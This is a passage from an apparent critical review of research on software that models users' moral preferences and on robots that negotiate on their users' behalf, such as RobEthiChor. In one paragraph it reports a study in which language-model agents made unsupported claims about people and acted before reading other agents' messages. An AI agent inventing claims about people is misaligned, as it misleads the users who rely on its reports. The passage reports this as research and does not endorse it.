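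They also assume that people behave consistently in similar situations. They presume that something, such as stress at work, has interfered when a helpful person acts selfishly. But *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) cites psychological research showing that people can change their moral judgements over time, and criticises most surveys of preferences for AI for ignoring this. EXOSOUL is meant to keep updating its profiles. To do so, the software would need some way to tell a lapse from a change of mind, because if it treated every exception as interference, the user's behaviour could never correct her profile.

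### Preferences the software may not act on

The 2024 model can record the fruit thief as "law defying", which soft ethics in Floridi's sense excludes. The 2026 article softens the example by changing "steal some" to "grab one", because people in many communities accept the practice. The article calls the change innocuous because it draws no results from the scenario. The change could matter in a survey, however. Most respondents in 2023 refused to *steal* fruit, but far fewer might refuse to *grab one*.

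The paper also defends recording unlawful preferences. It argues that asking about a preference is different from endorsing it, that built-in legal constraints will stop software from acting on it, and that including dubious preferences makes a profile more realistic.

The constraints would stop an unlawful act, but they might not stop the software from drawing conclusions from a user's willingness to commit one. If a user says she would pick an apple from an unattended tree, the 2026 model records a general tendency to choose actions that serve herself over actions that serve other people and social norms. Depending on how loosely the software matches situations, it could apply that tendency to a lawful choice and refuse to let a wheelchair user go ahead of her in a queue.

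A record of someone's willingness to break the law could also interest the police, an employer or an insurer, so collecting it could undermine the project's aim of protecting personal data. The simplest solution is to ask only about lawful choices. The profile would be less complete, but the software could not act on unlawful preferences anyway.

### A game instead of a form

De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, doubt that people can state their values directly, because many values are tacit and depend on context. They asked ten people to play themselves in a role-playing game about digital privacy. The players met in two groups of five, one for about an hour and a half and the other for about two hours, then compared their decisions with their own experiences. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a moral portrait of each player from the players' diaries,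 the researcher's notes and the later discussion.

A few days later, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions about new situations, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer for a café discount. The model correctly predicted 81% of the answers. It predicted 68% without the instructions and background material on anthropology, and 51%, about the same as random guessing, with only the players' data and no description of the game.

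This is the group's best evidence that a profile can anticipate a person's answers, but it comes from only ten people. The researchers do not compare the model with guessing the most common answer to each question, which could score well if most players agreed. They also had the model draft the test questions from the game's own scenarios, so the new situations were not very different from those in the game. And a person who refuses to scan a strange QR code may be acting out of caution rather than moral conviction. De Ninno and colleagues say they meant the comparison only to check whether the portraits were plausible, not to show that they could predict behaviour as such.

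None of the group's tests compares a profile with what the person actually did. Donati and colleagues appeal to the behaviourist idea that choices reveal preferences, but a hypothetical answer is not a choice. Someone can tick "yes" in the post office scenario without giving up the half hour that helping the clerk might take.

How much the gap between what a user says and what she does matters depends on what the profile is for. If the exoskeleton has to predict her behavior, researchers should observe what she does. If it has to act on her morals, what she says when calm may be a better guide than what she does in a hurry. Researchers could test this second kind of profile by showing people the decisions that software made for them and asking whether they accept those decisions.

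One player in the 2025 game shows how far the two aims can diverge. The player had a background in law enforcement and claimed to know a lot about digital security, but later agreed to scan the QR code without checking where it came from. The model correctly predicted only six of the player's ten answers. An exoskeleton that predicted the player perfectly would scan the code, but the player might well prefer one that didn't.

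## Experiments with machines that negotiate for their users

Even an accurate profile cannot settle a dispute between two users whose machines compete for the same thing. Inverardi's group therefore turned to automated negotiation, in which programs exchange offers until they reach a deal or stop without one. Most earlier systems bargained over prices and resources. In *Don't You Agree with My Ethics? Let's Negotiate!* (2023), Memon, Scoccia and colleagues, including Inverardi, proposed applying the method to ethics.

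One example is the contest for a parking space, moved to a hospital where both passengers have an emergency. Each car uses public rules, called hard ethics, which here are traffic law, and its passenger's private moral principles, called soft ethics. The passenger uploads these principles from her phone in order of importance. When the cars detect that they are competing for the same space, they exchange offers about what each will do, and each car judges the offers by its own passenger's principles. No single principle can rule out an option, so if every option violates something, the car looks for the least important violation. If no offer suits both sides, the cars follow hard ethics alone.

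The cars negotiate only because traffic law allows either of them to take the space, so falling back on that law does not settle which one should. They also need a tie-breaking rule, and the group's later robots use first come, first served.

The design also doesn't specify how to weigh principles against each other. Suppose one option violates the most important of a passenger's three principles, and another violates the two lesser ones. Memon and colleagues list several tactics, and these can lead to opposite choices. Protecting the most important principle means choosing the second option, while protecting as many principles as possible means choosing the first. The passenger's ranking of the principles is compatible with both tactics.

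### How RobEthiChor settles a dispute

RobEthiChor, the working system that Memon and colleagues published online in 2025, replaces the ordered list with grades. A user grades, typically from 1 to 5, dispositions such as giving precedence to injured people. She can give different grades for different contexts, such as an airport and a hospital. She also ticks the conditions that currently apply to her, such as being injured or elderly.

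When two robots need the same thing, they take turns making offers. An offer amounts to a request to go first, supported by one of the user's conditions, and each new offer a robot makes adds another condition. The receiving robot adds up the grades that its own user gives to the conditions in the offer. (It subtracts a grade if the action would work against the disposition, which does not happen in the example below.) It then scores its own user's full set of conditions using the same grades, and accepts only if the offer scores higher.

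In the example, Alice and Bob are at an airport, each in a wheelchair guided by a robot, and the lift has room for only one of them. Alice is an athlete with an injured leg. Bob is elderly and late for his flight, and his gate has just changed. Alice's airport grades are 2 for elderly people, 3 for injured people and 5 for people in an emergency.

| Offer | Conditions disclosed | Receiver's score for the offer | Receiver's score for own user | Difference | Result |
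|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob to Alice | Elderly | 2 | 4 | −2 | Refused |
| Alice to Bob | Injured | At most 5 | 7 | At most −2 | Refused |
| Bob to Alice | Elderly, emergency | 2 + 5 = 7 | 4 | 3 | Accepted |

Bob takes the lift and Alice waits. Memon and colleagues calculate only the first difference, and the others follow from their grades and scores. The 4 for Alice is meant to cover her injury and a fear of flying, but their table gives 3 for injury and no grade for fear of flying. Either the fear counts for 1 or the 4 is a mistake. If only the injury counted, the first difference would be −1 and her robot would still refuse.

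In the hospital version, the two robots meet in a narrow corridor. Bob's hospital profile favours injured people, so this time Alice goes first.

One merit of the method is that the loser gives way by her own standards. Alice waits because her own grades put Bob's situation above hers, a reason she can be expected to accept. The method also avoids deadlock between two generous users, since the first robot to receive a good enough offer accepts it. If the users are equally generous, however, the winner may depend on which robot happened to go first.

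Alice and Bob could also just talk to each other. Memon and colleagues reply that the two might not share a language, might be shy or might want to keep their circumstances private, and that people in separate cars cannot easily talk. The researchers would let users take back control where possible. At a lift door, a short conversation would often be enough.

### What the trials measured

Memon and colleagues tested the system on two small research robots, both Turtlebot 4s. The passengers were ten invented characters, with profiles drawn from 17 dispositions and 27 possible conditions. The researchers ran each of the 45 possible pairs of characters four times in the airport scenario and four times in the hospital scenario, for 360 runs in all.

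The robots agreed in 140 of the 180 airport runs (77.8%) and 132 of the 180 hospital runs (73.3%). A negotiation took 0.67 seconds on average and never much more than a second. Every pair had the same result in all four runs of a scenario, as expected from a fixed calculation, so the 360 runs amount to 90 different cases, of which 68 ended in agreement.

In the other 22 cases neither robot would give way, so the system applies its fallback, under which the robot that came first uses the lift and the other waits, looks for another lift or changes its plan. For these pairs, the personal profiles made no difference to who went first. The researchers included Alice and Bob in the ten characters, with fuller profiles than in the worked example, and their robots also failed to agree in the airport.

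The agreement rate is a poor guide to how often real users' robots would agree. If all the grades count in a person's favour, as they do in the example, the outcome depends on two comparisons. Alice's robot will eventually give way if Bob's full set of conditions scores higher than hers under her grades, and Bob's robot will give way if her set scores higher than his under his grades. The robots fail to agree only if neither would give way. The rate therefore depends on the characters the researchers invented, and different characters could have produced any figure from 0 to 100%. Memon and colleagues suspect that their narrow grading scale, from 1 to 5, reduced the number of agreements by making scores too similar.

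One researcher worked out by hand what should happen to each pair, given the profiles, and a second checked the results. The robots matched these expectations every time, which is good evidence that the software calculates the outcomes correctly. No user judged the outcomes, so the tests don't show whether a real passenger left outside the lift would think the decision fair. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no profiles from real people, and plan experiments on whether users accept the system.

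The researchers also tested much larger, randomly generated profiles. Negotiation time rose roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. With 25 dispositions and a tenth of the conditions active, the robots took about 0.3 seconds. With 100 dispositions and every condition active, they took 11.5 seconds, or 6.25 when an external computer did the work. Speed does not seem to be an obstacle, since nobody is likely to have 100 relevant conditions at once and the invented characters had at most eight. The more serious limits for a busy airport are that the system handles only two robots at a time and ignores deadlines.

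### Adding up reasons

The scoring rule settles the question that the 2023 design left open, but it treats an order of importance as a set of quantities. Alice's airport grades also include a 2 for people travelling with a pet, so an elderly traveller with a dog scores 4 and goes ahead of an injured traveller, who scores 3. If Alice had given both elderly people and pet owners a 1 instead, her order of importance would be the same, but the elderly dog owner would score 2 and go after the injured traveller.

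This matters because users may not think of their grades as amounts to be added. A person who gives 5 to emergencies and 2 to pets probably means that emergencies matter much more, and has not considered how many smaller claims should outweigh a large one. By Alice's grades, an elderly traveller with a sprained wrist and a cat scores 7 and goes ahead of someone about to miss a flight, who scores 5. If Alice thinks an emergency should always come first, she has no way to tell the robot.

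Conditions are also either true or false, so a sprained wrist counts as much as a broken leg. Some conditions overlap, and the system prevents the most obvious double counting by counting each disposition only once, however many of a user's conditions activate it. But an elderly man who walks badly because of a heart problem might still get points for his age, his disability and his health, although all three describe the same difficulty in getting to the gate.

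Memon and colleagues misleadingly call their rule utilitarian. A utilitarian would add up the benefits and harms to both people and choose the better total, but RobEthiChor never adds Alice's and Bob's interests together. Each robot compares the two claims by its own user's grades. If the robots disagree, they use the lift in order of arrival, even if one needs it much more than the other.

The group could keep the negotiation but change the scoring. Users might mark some dispositions as outranking any number of others, or choose between the passengers in a few concrete pairs so that software could work out the weights. Either method would take the user more effort than filling in a row of grades, but the result would be closer to what she thinks.

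### Disclosure and false claims

RobEthiChor keeps profiles private. Robots exchange only their users' conditions, a user may withhold any of them, and the robots delete what they have received when the job is over. The gradual offers can still disclose more than they need to, although Memon and colleagues say that they disclose only what is strictly necessary. In their own example, Bob's emergency scores 5 by Alice's grades, enough to beat her 4 on its own, so his robot disclosed his age unnecessarily. The robot could not work this out because it cannot see Alice's grades.

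Users disclose the most when negotiation fails, because a robot stops only after both sides have sent all their offers. By then, each robot has received every condition that the other user was willing to share. In about a quarter of the cases tested, the characters would have disclosed this information and still taken their turn by order of arrival. Memon and colleagues largely leave privacy and security outside the scope of their work, but they mention cryptographic methods that let two machines compute a result without showing each other their data. These methods would suit the problem well, since the robots only need to find out who goes first.

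Cryptography would not stop people from lying, however. Passengers scan their boarding cards, so the robots can check flight times, but Memon and colleagues don't describe a way to check an injury or illness. They assume the negotiation is cooperative. A healthy passenger could overtake Alice by falsely ticking a few boxes, and this would be easier if Alice's grades were more generous.

Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, analyse the general problem with an economic model. A planner distributes scarce items among people who can exaggerate how deserving they are, at a cost that rises with the size of the exaggeration. People benefit from exaggerating when the better chance of getting an item is worth more to them than the cost. Li and Qiu find that the planner sometimes does better by drawing lots among people with similar claims, because a slightly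 bigger claim then improves their chances less. Robots could likewise toss a coin when two scores are close. But this works only if lying has some cost. A false tick in an app has none, so people could tick enough boxes to raise their scores well above the others and avoid the coin toss.

Reichert and colleagues do more to guard against false claims. In their version, a single service robot in a shopping mall is guiding one person when another interrupts, and it negotiates internally between the two people's profiles. Users must prove some emergencies, for example with a boarding pass, and the robot infers others from its sensors. Reichert and colleagues say this limits deception, but they still assume a cooperative setting and leave deliberate cheating to future work.

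A user can also cheat without lying. Reichert and colleagues argue that their system does not favour the user, because her grades apply to everyone in the same condition. But an injured user can give injured people a 5 and everyone else a 1. Her robot will then hardly ever give way, while other people's robots may still give way to her. If no robot gives way, she takes her turn by order of arrival. Her grades can therefore only help her get the lift. Gogoll and Müller feared this temptation in personal settings for cars. The system could reduce it by asking people for their grades well before they know what condition they will be in, which would also be a better test of their principles.

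### One machine or several

The single robot in the mall raises the question of whether each user needs her own machine. Reichert and colleagues tested the robot in simulation with ten fictional users, and it gave the expected result in all 90 cases, usually within about 1.5 seconds. No second robot sees the users' data, but this one has to hold both complete profiles temporarily. It could therefore make the two comparisons directly, and the exchange of offers mostly serves to organise the calculation.

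Some independent evidence suggests that separate representatives can serve people worse than a shared one. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave language models tasks in which several users needed the same limited resource. In one, patients sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Success meant that the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. When the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, a single coordinator did better than a team with one agent per patient for all five models tested. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the success rate was 92.6% for the single coordinator and 56.9% for the team. In another task, where agents arranged group meals and trips, agents based on two Claude models made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the team runs. Claude Opus 5, one of those two models,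 was also used to judge the claims.

These agents converse freely, whereas RobEthiChor follows a fixed procedure, and the comparison partly favours the procedure. Paliskara and colleagues found that agents often placed an order before reading messages from other users' agents. When they reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 62% to 73% of the cases succeeded. RobEthiChor similarly makes a robot wait for a reply before it acts. In the clinic, the two Claude teams outperformed their coordinators once they had firmer instructions. Separate agents can therefore work well if someone carefully designs the rules for how they interact, but this gives the designer a good deal of power.

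In these experiments, the robot's producer also designs the user's software. Memon and colleagues imagine a single company that makes both the robots and the app in which passengers enter their profiles, and a profile carries over only to services built on the same architecture. In Reichert and colleagues' design, the robot's provider also supplies the app. They warn that designers may build in their own ethics when they choose which dispositions to list, and recommend involving ethicists and users. These designs are closer to a producer's settings menu than to the independent exoskeleton that Inverardi proposed.

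### People with no robot to speak for them

Neither system takes account of bystanders. If a wheelchair user pushed by her daughter wants the same airport lift, no robot makes an offer for her, and the two machines may reach an agreement without considering her. Autili and colleagues address this problem in their position paper of February 2026. Three of its four authors also worked on RobEthiChor.

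The monitoring drone can change its route, its sensors and the data it collects while it flies. More frequent flights produce better environmental data, but they also disturb wildlife and intrude on people below. Aviation rules set the outer limits, but the right balance within them varies, because animals may be more sensitive in one season than another, and people expect more privacy near their homes than in a nature reserve. Some conflicts may appear only once the drone is in use, for example when a community holds an event under its usual route.

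Autili and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot set the drone's ethics in advance and should instead specify how the drone will collect preferences, revise them and resolve conflicts between them, leaving "empty slots" in the software for the preferences themselves. RobEthiChor does a small part of this by switching to another profile when the context changes, but the grades in each profile stay the same until the user edits them. Autili and colleagues also want negotiation to deal with values such as privacy and sustainability "without collapsing them into a single utility function", whereas RobEthiChor combines its grades into one such function.

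If a drone revises preferences during use by learning from feedback, an organised campaign could manipulate it. Autili and colleagues ask how to prevent this but offer no method. They also want the drone to record which preferences and circumstances led to each decision, so that others can check the decision later. Keeping such records is hard to combine with deleting users' information as soon as the job is done, as RobEthiChor is meant to do.

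The hardest question is who should represent residents who have never heard of the drone. The operator could write a default profile for them, but would then be deciding how much of their privacy to trade for its own data. A town council would have a better claim to represent them, although a resident who cared more about privacy than her neighbours would still be outvoted. Wildlife cannot state a preference, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give to leaving it undisturbed.

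A legal minimum height over houses would protect residents whether or not anyone negotiated for them. In the group's terms, this would be hard ethics. A related paper that Inverardi co-wrote, *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), describes a separate component that monitors a system as it runs and enforces social, legal and ethical rules. A rule that no user can bargain away probably protects people who are absent from the negotiation better than a profile that a stranger has filled in for them.
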